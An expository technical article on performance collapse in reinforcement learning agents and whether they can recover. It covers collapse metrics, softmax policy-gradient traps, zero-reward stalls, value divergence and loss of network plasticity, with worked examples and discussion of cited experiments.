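# Recovery after collapse in reinforcement learning: whether a failed agent can be restored, and by what means

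## What collapse and recovery mean, and how they are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers use it to train agents that play video games and control robots, and to train language models. An agent can learn its task well and then, as training continues, lose most of what it had gained. Collapse is the usual name for such a loss when it is large and lasting. Recovery means regaining the earlier performance, with or without outside help. An engineer can keep training a collapsed agent, reinitialise part of its network, load an older copy or correct the reward, but these remedies do not all restore the same thing.

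### The training loop

In Walker2d, a standard test task in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library, an agent has to learn to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. At each step of the simulation, the agent receives an observation (the positions and speeds of the robot's joints), chooses an action (the torques to apply to them), and receives a reward. Under the default settings, the reward is one point for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls, defined as a torso height outside 0.8 to 2.0 metres or a tilt of more than one radian.

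The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, here a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over torques. The return is the total reward of one episode. A robot that walks at two metres per second for a full episode collects about 1,000 points for staying up and 2,000 for speed, so its return is about 3,000. Many agents also train a value network, or critic, to predict the return the policy will earn from a given state. The advantage is the difference between how an action turned out and what the critic predicted, and it is positive when the action went better than expected.

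During training, the robot walks, the agent records what happened, and an optimiser adjusts the network weights. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Some algorithms keep the records in a replay buffer so that the agent can continue learning from them. The programmer occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

When a bad update damages an image classifier in supervised learning, the dataset is unchanged, so the next batch of images is as informative as the last. The walking robot has no fixed dataset. If an update leaves it falling over after twenty steps, its next batch of experience contains only twenty-step falls and no examples of a steady stride. In *Ctrl-Z*, Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019) describe this as a recursive procedure in which an improving agent supplies itself with useful data, while an agent that has got worse may gather data too poor for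 it to recover quickly. They also note that early stopping, the standard protection in supervised learning, does not carry over directly. Early stopping halts training when the error on held-out data stops improving, which assumes that the data stay the same.

The training data change even when learning goes well. A robot that learns to walk farther, for example, reaches states it has not seen before. Many agents compute their training targets from their own value predictions, so the targets also change during training, as *Adam on Local Time* (2024) explains.

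### Two families of algorithm

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of actions with a negative one. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO collects a batch of experience, makes several passes over it, discards it and collects another. Several passes over one batch can carry the policy far from the one that gathered the data, so PPO tracks the ratio *r* between the new and the old probability of each action and maximises the average of

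min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where *A* is the advantage, the clip function holds *r* inside the stated interval, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10 and the action went well. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings no additional gain. If the action went badly, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, for instance by making a bad action more likely: the full penalty then applies, without clipping.

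Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. The same algorithm without clipping scored −0.39, because on one task it ended far below a random policy. The rule is still in use, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in the same form as background to its own method. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy too far but doesn't prevent it from happening. All actions share one set of weights, so an update made for one state can still push the policy too far in another. OpenAI's teaching guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* says that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and its code stops updating on a batch once the KL divergence, a measure of how much the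 two policies differ, passes a threshold. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents with clipping for longer than common benchmarks do, and performance still collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks.

Value-based methods train a network to estimate the return that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state, and derive the agent's behaviour from these estimates. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state, so an overestimate in one state can spread to the states that lead to it. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which play Atari games, pick the action with the highest estimate. For robots with continuous torques, the related algorithms DDPG and TD3 train a second network, the policy, to output actions to which the value network, or critic,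 assigns high values. All three algorithms store each step in a replay buffer as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and train on random samples from it. After a collapse, an agent with a buffer can therefore still train on experience from before the collapse, until newer and worse experience displaces it, whereas a PPO agent has only the experience its current policy collects.

### Measuring the fall and the recovery

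Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, give two simple measures of the fall, which they devised for an experiment that provoked collapses by corrupting the advantage signal:

collapse depth = peak return − lowest return

collapse ratio = collapse depth ÷ peak return

The depth of a collapse is the peak return before the disturbance minus the lowest return during it, and the ratio is that depth divided by the peak. If nobody provoked the collapse, both returns can come from the training curve. On this scale, a ratio below 0.3 is mild, one from 0.3 up to 0.5 is moderate, and one of 0.5 or more is severe. If the walking robot's return falls from 3,000 to 1,200, the depth is 1,800 and the ratio is 0.6, so the collapse is severe.

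The regaining of performance needs measures of its own. Zhang and colleagues report a "recovery efficiency" without giving a formula for it, so two explicit quantities are more useful. The fraction recovered is the share of the loss that the agent has won back:

fraction recovered = (later return − lowest return) ÷ collapse depth

If a robot's return falls from 3,000 to 1,200 and later rises to 2,700, the robot has regained 1,500 of the 1,800 points it lost, or 83%. This is easy to confuse with its return as a percentage of the old peak, which is 90%. A robot that falls only from 3,000 to 2,600 and never improves again is still at 87% of its peak, though it has recovered none of its loss. Recovery time is the amount of training between a stated starting point, such as the end of the disturbance, and the moment when the return reaches a stated level and stays there. If a run has not recovered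 by the time training stops, the training since the starting point is only a lower bound on its recovery time.

The collapse ratio has a weakness, because it treats a return of zero as the natural floor. On a task where an untrained agent already scores 1,000, a fall from 3,000 to 1,200 wipes out 90% of what the agent had learned, and the ratio is still 0.6. Where returns can go negative, the ratio can exceed 1. An older set of measures handles this better. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, divide by the range between the starting performance and the 95th percentile of performance. They also borrowed the idea of drawdown from finance:

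drawdown at time *T* = return at *T* − highest return before *T*

For the walking robot, the drawdown is −1,800 at the bottom and −300 once the return is back at 2,700. To summarize a whole run, Chan and colleagues average the worst few per cent of its drawdowns, a statistic called conditional value at risk. They call this long-term risk because it includes slow declines as well as sudden drops. Their short-term risk applies the same averaging to the changes from one evaluation to the next. When they compared common algorithms on simulated robot tasks, SAC and TD3 reached similar median performance, but SAC did better on every measure of reliability during training.

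Other researchers have used these measures. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) used drawdown risk to measure sudden degradation within single runs, and *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the same measure to agents that learn to control a simulated epidemic. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on Chan and colleagues' measures of how widely returns vary.

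Drawdown risk measures how far an agent falls much better than it measures whether the agent recovers. For example, suppose two robots are each evaluated 100 times and scored on their worst five drawdowns. Both fall from 3,000 to 1,200, but one returns to 3,000 after five evaluations and the other stays at 1,200. Both runs score −1,800. Long-term risk also depends on how often the agent is evaluated, because more frequent testing catches more extreme highs and lows. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing it only between runs with the same evaluation schedule. The same caution applies to collapse depth, which is calculated from a single highest and a single lowest reading.

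### What collapse is not

During a plateau, the return stops rising but does not fall. The agent may have reached the limit of the task or of its exploration, but it has lost no performance that could be restored.

Catastrophic forgetting happens when an agent loses an earlier skill by training on something else. For example, a robot might learn to climb stairs and lose the ability to walk on flat ground, even though its return on the stairs may be excellent. Dasagi and colleagues distinguish this problem, which they associate with learning several tasks in sequence, from the one they study, in which a single policy gets worse at its only task. The two problems can overlap, because an agent with one task can also overwrite what it learned about states it no longer visits.

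Recovery from collapse takes place across many episodes and requires a different policy from the one that is failing. A robot that stumbles and regains its balance has recovered only in the everyday sense. For example, Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to get up off the ground while cubes pelted it. The policy had already learned to get up, and its weights did not change as the humanoid did so.

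Engineers also use "recovery" to mean resuming a training run after a computer crash. They reload the latest checkpoint and continue, because the crash did not harm what the agent had learned. After a collapse, however, the latest checkpoint may contain the damage.

### What can have failed

At least four different faults can cause a fall in return. One is a lack of useful experience. The network may still be able to learn, but the policy no longer reaches the states from which it could learn to walk. Good data from elsewhere, such as an old replay buffer or another agent's recordings, could then be enough to restore the skill.

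Good data will not help if the network has lost its ability to learn, which researchers call plasticity. In the collapsed PPO agents that Moalla and colleagues examined, the units in the last hidden layer were dead, meaning their output no longer varied with the input. The policy gave nearly uniform action probabilities that were the same in every state. Moalla and colleagues call this collapse irrecoverable because the networks had also become worse at fitting new targets. Their judgement covers continued training, but not what happens if someone replaces part of the network.

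A run of bad updates can overwrite the weights that encode a skill, such as a walking agent's stride, while leaving the agent able to collect the data it needs and learn the skill again. The skill can then be restored from a checkpoint saved before the collapse or relearned through further training.

The return is also a poor guide when the reward is badly specified. A policy can earn more and more reward while the behaviour its designers wanted decays, and this decay does not show up in the collapse ratio or the drawdown. Language models often learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes PPO training in which the distribution of the reward model's scores was stable at first and grew a long tail after the language model's outputs had degenerated, and it argues that the best results come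 before that point. Engineers who restore such a model from a checkpoint and resume training on the same reward can expect the same decline.

Several of these faults can occur together, and one can cause another. For example, a policy whose performance has dropped collects poor data, and long training on that data may overwrite its remaining skill.

### Prevention and cure

Much of the research on collapse tests safeguards that are in place from the first step of training. In a typical example, *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ordinary PPO gradually got worse over long training on several simulated robot tasks, while PPO agents whose weights were kept within fixed bounds continued to improve. Moalla and colleagues made collapse less severe by penalising changes in the network's internal activity throughout training. These results are evidence that the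 safeguards help prevent collapse, but they do not show whether the same methods would restore an agent that has already collapsed. They might not, since bounds on the weights, for example, may keep units from dying without reviving dead ones.

To test whether a remedy cures collapse, the experimenter must start with a collapsed agent, apply the remedy to one copy, train another for just as long without it, and compare the two. The untreated copy shows whether the agent would have recovered without the remedy. A freshly initialised agent with the same training budget is a useful third comparison, because a remedy that only matches it has no advantage over starting again. Some methods fall between prevention and cure. Dasagi and colleagues reload an earlier policy whenever performance drops significantly, which treats a decline that has already begun, but so early that a deep collapse may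 never develop.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the walking robot is back at 2,700. It may be walking for the whole episode at 1.7 metres per second, slightly slower than before, or it may be walking at its old speed and falling over after 900 steps. The fraction recovered is 83% in both cases, although only the slower robot can be relied on to stay upright.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) describes a robot-arm policy that scored well on recorded data but failed every trial when it controlled the arm. Jia had compressed the policy from twelve network layers to eight. On recorded data, the smaller policy kept 99.6% of the original's accuracy at predicting the gripper and had the same error in the direction of movement. When the policies controlled a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket, the smaller one succeeded in 0 of 72 trials and the original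 in 40. Jia then trained the smaller policy further, replacing half of the training data with recordings of the original succeeding at the task. On starting positions that the recordings did not cover, its successes rose from 0 to 18 in 36 trials, compared with 17 for the original, and its successful grasps rose from 17 to 34. An otherwise identical training run without the recordings never produced more than 1 success in 36 trials.

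Jia checked more than the success rate because "parity of a single scalar can hide an unhealed policy". The damaged policy commanded too little upward movement, and after the repair this error almost disappeared on the four starting positions where Jia measured it. Jia also added a constant upward push to every command, in increasing strengths. As the push grew, the repaired policy's successes fell from 22 to 14 to 0 out of 36, and the original's fell similarly, from 19 to 8 to 0. The repair had therefore restored the success rate, the pattern of movement and the response to disturbance. However, the case covers only one task in one simulator, and the damage came from compressing a policy that had learned by imitation. It supports this way of checking a recovery, but it is not evidence that agents that collapse during reinforcement learning would respond to the same repair.

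## Whether a collapsed agent recovers without help

The simplest response to a collapse is to keep training and wait. To test how well this works, Zhang and colleagues caused collapses on purpose. They trained a PPO agent normally, saved 23 checkpoints when it was scoring well, and resumed training from each. For a while they corrupted the learning signal by flipping the sign of each advantage with a fixed probability, so that an action that had gone well could be treated as one that had gone badly. Then they stopped flipping signs and continued training. The task and the reward stayed the same throughout.

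Flipping the sign of each advantage with probability *q* multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2*q*. At *q* = 0.3, the agent still learns in the right direction, but at 40% of the usual strength. At 0.5, the average is zero and the updates are only noise. At 0.7, the agent on average learns to do the opposite of what worked. Zhang and colleagues tried all three values of *q* on a few of the checkpoints. Across all 23 checkpoints, they counted 11 mild collapses, 8 moderate ones and 4 severe ones.

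The agent recovered quickly from a mild collapse. Recovery from severe collapses was harder, and from one checkpoint the agent did not recover before the run ended. Zhang and colleagues call that collapse irreversible, though the agent might have recovered with more training. They did not look inside the network, so the cause could be a very bad policy, dead units like those Moalla and colleagues found in collapsed PPO agents, or both.

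### The learning-rate controller

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. From each checkpoint, they trained a second agent with a controller that cuts the learning rate by 15% whenever the return drops sharply between updates. The agent with the controller reached a higher final return than the one without it in 13 of the 23 cases and had better recovery efficiency in 12.

The controller's results are close to what chance would produce. If it made no difference, it would still win 13 or more of 23 comparisons 34% of the time, and 12 or more half the time. It would have needed 17 wins to pass the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided sign test. Its best result was on moderate collapses, where it won 6 of 8 comparisons on recovery efficiency, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. On mild collapses it won only 4 of 11. All the checkpoints also came from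 one training run, so the 23 comparisons are not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger than these figures indicate.

The abstract nevertheless claims higher average returns and significantly fewer late training failures under reward corruption. The experiments contain no reward corruption, only advantages with flipped signs. The method section defines a controller that reacts to the variance of the critic's prediction errors, but the experiments test one that reacts to falling returns. Because this controller was already running while the signs were being flipped, it sometimes made the collapse shallower, which is prevention rather than recovery. The plain PPO runs are more useful because they show how far an agent recovers without help.

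### Why a deep collapse lasts longer

Four severe collapses from one training run are weak evidence that depth matters, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect it. Suppose an agent makes a single decision between two actions, where the good action's reward is Δ higher than the bad one's and the policy chooses the good action with probability *p*. Most policies over a fixed set of actions use the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a score computed by the network. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that under exact gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, each score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage.

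The advantage of the good action is (1 − *p*)Δ and that of the bad action is −*p*Δ. The good action's score therefore rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, the bad action's score falls at the same rate, and the gap between them grows at 2Δ*p*(1 − *p*). A small change in the gap changes the probability by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, which gives

d*p*/d*t* = 2Δ*p*²(1 − *p*)²

The square on *p* is what makes deep collapses slow. One factor of *p* is there because the agent rarely tries the good action, and the other because the softmax function is nearly flat when one action dominates. Integrating from the starting probability up to *p* = 1/2 gives the time the policy needs to reach even odds:

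*T* = [1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*) + 2 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)] ÷ 2Δ

The table gives this time for Δ = 1, along with the chance that a batch of 50 sampled actions contains no good one.

| Starting *p* | Time to reach *p* = 1/2 | Chance that a batch of 50 misses the good action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 54 | 61% |
| 0.001 | 506 | 95% |

For small *p* the time is close to 1/(2Δ*p*), so a policy that is ten times less likely to choose the good action needs nearly ten times as long. Dividing the time by the step size gives the number of updates, so at a step size of 0.01 the last row is about 50,000 updates. With Δ = 1, an agent at *p* = 0.001 needs nine times as long to recover as one at *p* = 0.01, but their average rewards differ by only 0.009. That difference is too small to notice on a training curve, so measuring collapse depth from returns won't distinguish the two agents.

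If the advantages were exactly reversed, Δ in the equation would change sign and *p* would fall along the same path at the same speed. Under exact gradient flow, an agent can therefore undo a period of reversed learning in the time the reversal lasted. But real training takes finite steps, and a single oversized update can move the scores so far that *p* drops from 0.5 to 0.001 at once. Gradient flow then needs 506 units of time to bring it back.

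Sampling makes the recovery time less certain. At *p* = 0.001, the agent needs an average of about twenty batches of 50 to try the good action once. If the agent subtracts the correct average reward, a batch of only bad actions produces almost no update. Without that subtraction, if the bad action earns a positive reward, each such batch makes the bad action more likely, and the rare good sample has to outweigh those updates.

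### Traps with more than two actions

With two actions and exact gradients, the probability of the better action always rises, but with three, the probability of the best action can fall first. Suppose that three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.861, so the second action has a small positive advantage of 0.039, but only because the worst action lowers the average. Each action's score changes in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the second action's score rises 26 times as fast as the best action's. The policy therefore chooses the second action more often before it starts to shift away from it, which Mei and Osband call self-trapping.

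*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows how much the starting point matters. In one example, a policy that gave the best action a probability of 0.05 and the other two actions 0.01 and 0.94 was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities were swapped, so that the best action started at 0.01, the policy first moved towards a worse action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it, even though the two starting policies would have earned nearly the same return.

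Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, named this sensitivity to the starting point the softmax gravity well, and showed that it arises whenever gradient ascent maximises an expected value through a softmax. To remedy it, they replace the softmax with the escort transformation, another function for turning scores into probabilities. The delay can compound in problems with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the score of the best action at some states keeps falling through a long early stage, until the policy has improved at others. The effect also occurs outside games and control. *Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a softmax policy for choosing training examples. From one unfavourable initialisation, the policy's results dipped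 to their lowest point around epoch 15.

These analyses start from a badly initialised policy rather than a collapsed one. The difference does not matter for a policy stored as a table of scores, because gradient flow depends only on the current scores. It can matter for a neural network, because the collapse may also have changed the hidden layers. The listed times also do not predict recovery times for a robot or a game-playing agent, whose actions share weights and whose optimiser may rescale small gradients. They do explain why two agents with the same poor return can have very different prospects. The loss of policy entropy in language models is a version of the same problem.

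### When failure pays exactly nothing

So far, the gradient has been small but not zero. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies a task where it can vanish completely. An agent buys advertising space in five auctions per episode, against a rival who always bids 5. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays its bid. The agent pays for each win at once but receives the campaign's value at the end, in proportion to the number of advertisements shown. If it loses all five auctions, it pays and receives nothing, so its return is zero. The best bids are just above 5, right next to losing bids.

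REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return that followed:

update = Σ ∇ log π(action) × return

If every return in a batch is zero, the update is also zero, so the policy doesn't change until a batch contains a winning bid. The agent draws its bids from a normal distribution whose standard deviation can shrink to 0.1. At that standard deviation, an agent with an average bid of 4.8 wins about 2% of the time, or about six times in a batch of 250, so it can still recover. If its average bid is 4.5, a winning bid has to be at least five standard deviations above the average. That happens about once in 14,000 batches, so the agent would wait far longer than any training run.

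Kumar and colleagues started their agents at an average bid of 10, which wins every auction, and trained each configuration with three random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward had reached at least 5 and then averaged less than 1 over the last 100 epochs. They tested REINFORCE and an actor-critic, which replaces the observed return with a learned critic's estimates. The clearest collapses were in the actor-critic at an intermediate learning rate, where the reward in all three runs rose substantially, fell to near zero and stayed there until training ended at 500 epochs.

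They then tried two safeguards. Step-size control rescales each update to move the weights no farther than a fixed distance. Softplus outputs replace ReLU, the network's usual output function, with a smooth curve that always has some slope. ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Each cell in the table covers nine runs, three seeds at each of three settings. The REINFORCE column is for the version without a baseline.

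| Safeguard | REINFORCE | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 collapsed, 4 earned little | 6 collapsed |
| Step-size control | None collapsed | Some collapsed or earned little |
| Softplus outputs | None collapsed | None collapsed, 6 earned little |
| Both | None collapsed | 5 collapsed |

The softplus result for the actor-critic is weaker than it looks. Most of those runs learned too slowly to reach the region where collapse occurs. When Kumar and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained for 1,000 epochs, all three runs collapsed. REINFORCE with softplus outputs also failed at ten times the largest learning rate in the table.

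Adding a baseline, which subtracts a predicted return from the actual one, did not change the outcomes with ReLU outputs and a fixed learning rate. With softplus outputs and a moderate learning rate, REINFORCE without a baseline repeatedly dropped out of the high-reward region and came back, and the baseline made those drops much rarer. The agent recovered from these drops without help, in the same environment where other agents never returned. This fits Kumar and colleagues' account, in which an agent can recover while it still wins some auctions. Once it wins none, a baseline produces nonzero updates, but they do not reliably point upwards.

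The actor-critic's value estimates were also wrong. Near one of the collapses, with two auctions left, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with simulated outcomes under the same policy. In the simulations, a losing bid just below 5 was worth about 10, because the agent could still win the last auction, and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic estimated about 0 for the losing bid and about −5 for the winning bid. It had learned almost nothing about the payment at the end of the episode, so its estimate for a win reflected little more than the price. Every update based on those estimates pushed the bids down. Smaller steps only slow this process, which may be why step-size control protected REINFORCE better than the actor-critic.

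All of these safeguards were in place from the first epoch, so the results are about preventing collapse. Step-size control could conceivably help a collapsed agent too, because it enlarges weak gradients as well as shrinking strong ones, so a single lucky win would produce a full-sized step. It could not help on a batch with no wins, because the gradient would be zero and rescaling would leave it at zero. Kumar and colleagues did not try turning it on after a collapse.

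### When the cause is outside the agent

A collapse can also end almost as soon as its cause is removed. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) trained agents on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a player can only pass or bet. Each agent learned by playing both sides. Halfway through training, Kujur took away the first player's ability to bet, so that player had to pass and then fold whenever the opponent bet, losing one chip each time.

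In a five-seed version of the experiment, the first player's average reward was −0.035 before the restriction and −0.927 during it. After 5,000 episodes Kujur allowed betting again, and the average over the next 10,000 episodes was −0.025. The agent recovered fully, with no change to its weights or its algorithm. Kujur reports that recovery took four episodes, but four hands of cards are too few to estimate an average reward, so the 10,000-episode average is stronger evidence.

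The depth of the collapse almost exactly matches a calculation from the rules. The opponent's best reply to a player who always folds is to bet every time, which would bring the first player's reward to −1. But the opponent chose at random in 15% of its decisions, and half of those choices were passes. In the resulting 7.5% of hands, the players compared cards and the first player broke even on average, which brings the expected reward to −0.925.

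Most of the damage came from the opponent's learning, not the restriction itself. When Kujur froze the agent's learning as the restriction began, its reward fell only to −0.141. It fell to −0.228 against a fixed opponent that had already learned the game-theoretic optimum. When the first player could no longer bet on its opening move but could still call or fold later, its reward stayed at −0.065, because that one remaining decision was enough to stop the opponent from winning by betting every hand.

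The reversal was probably so fast partly because of how the agent stored its knowledge. It used tabular Q-learning, a value-based method that keeps a separate number for each action in each situation and updates only the number for the action the agent has just taken. While betting was forbidden, the values for betting did not change, and the values for passing sank towards −1. As soon as betting was legal again, the agent went back to it because it had the higher value. Kujur similarly concludes that the restriction had maintained the collapse without corrupting what the agent had learned.

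A neural network offers less protection, because all its outputs share weights and training on one action can change the values of the others. Kujur warns that the reversal, which was measured only on tables, may not carry over to deeper networks. Small deep Q-networks collapsed further than the tables did, to −0.994. In Zhang's experiment, the disturbance also ended and training returned to normal, but the flipped signs had already changed the policy, so ending the disturbance only started the recovery. It is worth checking first whether something in the environment changed, such as an actuator breaking or a command being disabled. If so, restoring it may be enough, but reloading an earlier checkpoint without restoring it would not be.

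### Value estimates that diverge and return

A value-based agent's estimates can go wrong for a time and then recover without intervention. Such errors are a known risk when an agent combines three things: a value function that shares weights between states, targets that include the network's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being learned. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

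Diverging value estimates can recover when the training data changes, as a small example shows. State A leads to state B, B ends the episode, and neither gives any reward, so the true value of both is zero. The agent estimates these values with a single weight *w*, as *w* for A and 2*w* for B. Suppose *w* starts at 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above the current estimate of 1, so training on A raises *w*. A higher *w* raises the estimate for B, which raises the target for A again. If the agent trains only on A, *w* grows without limit. Training on B lowers *w*, because the target for B is its true value of zero. Each update on A increases *w* by 0.98 times the learning rate times *w*, and each update on B reduces it by 4 times the learning rate times *w*. The estimates therefore diverge only while A appears more than about four times as often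 as B in the training data. If A becomes less frequent than that, they shrink back to zero without any repair.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues studied diverging value estimates in deep Q-networks on Atari games. With rewards clipped to at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so any larger estimate must be wrong. Unbounded growth was uncommon, but estimates could rise far above 100 and later come back down, which the researchers called soft divergence.

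The estimates can recover in this way without the agent recovering. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate plays equally well if all its estimates are too high by the same amount, but it can play badly with plausible estimates if their order is wrong. The auction critic's values of 0 and −5 were in the wrong order, yet they would have passed any test for divergence.

### Forcing the agent to explore

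If a collapsed agent has stopped producing useful experience, one way to supply some is to override its policy and make it try something else. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) does this in a 20-by-20 grid with a penalty zone in the middle. A second network learns to predict how much the agent is about to lose. If it predicts a large loss and the agent is inside the zone, the program forces a random move, at most once every eleven steps.

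Over ten runs, deep Q-networks with this addition learned to reach the goal, while ordinary ones and those with a curiosity bonus almost never did. The comparison does not show why, because the addition has the location of the penalty zone built in, while the other agents have to learn it. The ordinary agent also already made at least 10% of its moves at random, about as many as the addition could force, so a fairer comparison would have been with an agent that made extra random moves inside the zone. Nor is the result a recovery from collapse as defined here, because the ordinary agents almost never learned the task and the forced moves were available from the start of training.

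Forced exploration is also less useful for policy-gradient agents than for Q-learning. Suppose a program makes the agent take the good action a tenth of the time, although the policy would choose it with probability 0.001. To keep the gradient correct, the algorithm must weight each of those samples by 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or one hundredth. The batches now contain the good action, but the average update is as small as before, so the figure of 506 units in the two-action example does not change. Q-learning needs no such correction. It updates the forced action's estimate in full, and a few good outcomes can be enough to make that action the preferred one.

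Mei and Osband's method, Delightful Policy Gradient, changes the update instead of the behaviour. It gives each sampled action a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the product of its advantage and its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). A rare action therefore counts almost fully if it went well and hardly at all if it went badly. This stops the worst action from making the second-best look good, which is what deepened the three-action trap. The method does not help when there are only two actions. The bound they prove on the escape time contains a factor of 1 divided by the probability of leaving the dominant action, which with two actions is 1/*p* again.

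They also tested whether a network can escape a bad policy. They trained a network for recognising handwritten digits to give the same wrong answer to every image, for anything from 1 to 10,000 steps. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They ran each setting 100 times. With the ordinary policy gradient, the final error was higher the longer the network had trained on the wrong answer. With the new method, it was about the same however long that training had lasted. This is direct evidence that a neural network recovers more slowly from a more entrenched bad policy, and that a different update rule can help after the damage has happened. The networks had never known the right answers, however, so the test doesn't show whether a lost skill can return.

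The same paper also constructs an example in which the new method fails. A single weight sets the probability of an action in two equally common situations. The action's reward is 10 in the first and −100 in the second, so the agent should never take it. The ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid it, but the new method reduces the effect of the large loss because the action has become rare. It settles at a probability of about 0.12, for an average loss of about 5 per episode.

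### Demonstrations and better starting points

Demonstrations get around the problem of rare actions. If the agent learns to imitate recordings of the good action, each recording contributes to the update however unlikely the policy was to choose it. In the two-action example, raising the log-probability of the good action by gradient flow gives

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)²

with one factor of *p* where the reward gradient has two. The time to reach even odds from *p* = 0.01 falls from 54 units to 2.8, and from *p* = 0.001 it falls from 506 to 4.0. Mei and colleagues proved that fitting log-probabilities through a softmax converges slowly, an effect they call softmax damping, but in this example the slow part comes at the end, as *p* approaches 1. By then the agent takes the good action often enough for its own experience to take over.

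Jia's repair of the compressed robot-arm policy also worked only with recordings of successful trials. An agent that collapsed during reinforcement learning may be harder to repair by imitation, because its network may have lost plasticity. If the cause of the collapse remains, such as a critic that assigns winning bids a lower value than losing ones, further reinforcement learning can undo what imitation restored.

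Starting episodes from good states helps when the agent rarely reaches the reward. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row and a damaged agent gets each one right half the time. From the beginning, it reaches the reward on average once in 1,024 episodes, but from a state two choices before the end, it succeeds once in four. The programmer can move the starting point back toward the beginning as the agent improves. A walking robot that always falls after twenty steps could begin some episodes in mid-stride, provided the simulator can restore a saved state.

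Starting from a better state does not help an agent that no longer tries the right action. Suppose a collapsed bidder began its last auction with some advertisements already shown. It would collect part of the campaign's value whatever it bid. Its return would no longer be zero, but it would be the same for every losing bid, so the bidder would learn nothing about bidding higher. A few recorded wins would provide that information.

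Kumar's collapsed bidders would suit a test of this cure well. An experimenter could take a bidder that has earned nothing for 100 epochs, give it a few recorded wins to imitate, and compare it with two controls, an untreated copy and a fresh agent. The actor-critic test would also need a copy with a retrained critic, because imitation alone would leave the critic's misleading estimates in place.

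## How training damages a network's ability to learn

Training on recorded successes can repair an agent only if its network can still learn. Researchers call this ability plasticity and often judge it by comparing the network with a freshly initialised one. Ordinary training gradually damages plasticity, and in the PPO agents that Moalla and colleagues studied, the damage began long before performance collapsed.

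### From changing targets to dead units

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum (the pre-activation) through an activation function. ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while tanh maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. The training signal that reaches a unit's weights is proportional to the slope of this function at the current sum. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at a sum of 1 but only 0.0002 at a sum of 5. The slope of ReLU is zero at every negative sum.

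An agent's training targets keep changing, so the optimiser repeatedly refits the network, starting each time from the previous round's weights. The weights tend to grow, and the pre-activations grow with them. A tanh unit can end up on the flat part of its curve. A ReLU unit's pre-activation can become negative in every state the agent visits, so that the unit always outputs zero and gets no training signal. A dead unit of this kind can revive only if the agent meets states that make its pre-activation positive, or if earlier layers change its inputs.

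A single update can do much of this damage in a wide layer. Adam, the usual optimiser, normally changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate. In Moalla's Atari network, each unit in the last hidden layer has 3,136 inputs, and the learning rate was 0.00025. If the inputs average 1 and all the weights move down together, one update lowers the unit's pre-activation by 0.78. The inputs are outputs of other ReLU units, so they are never negative and the changes add up more easily.

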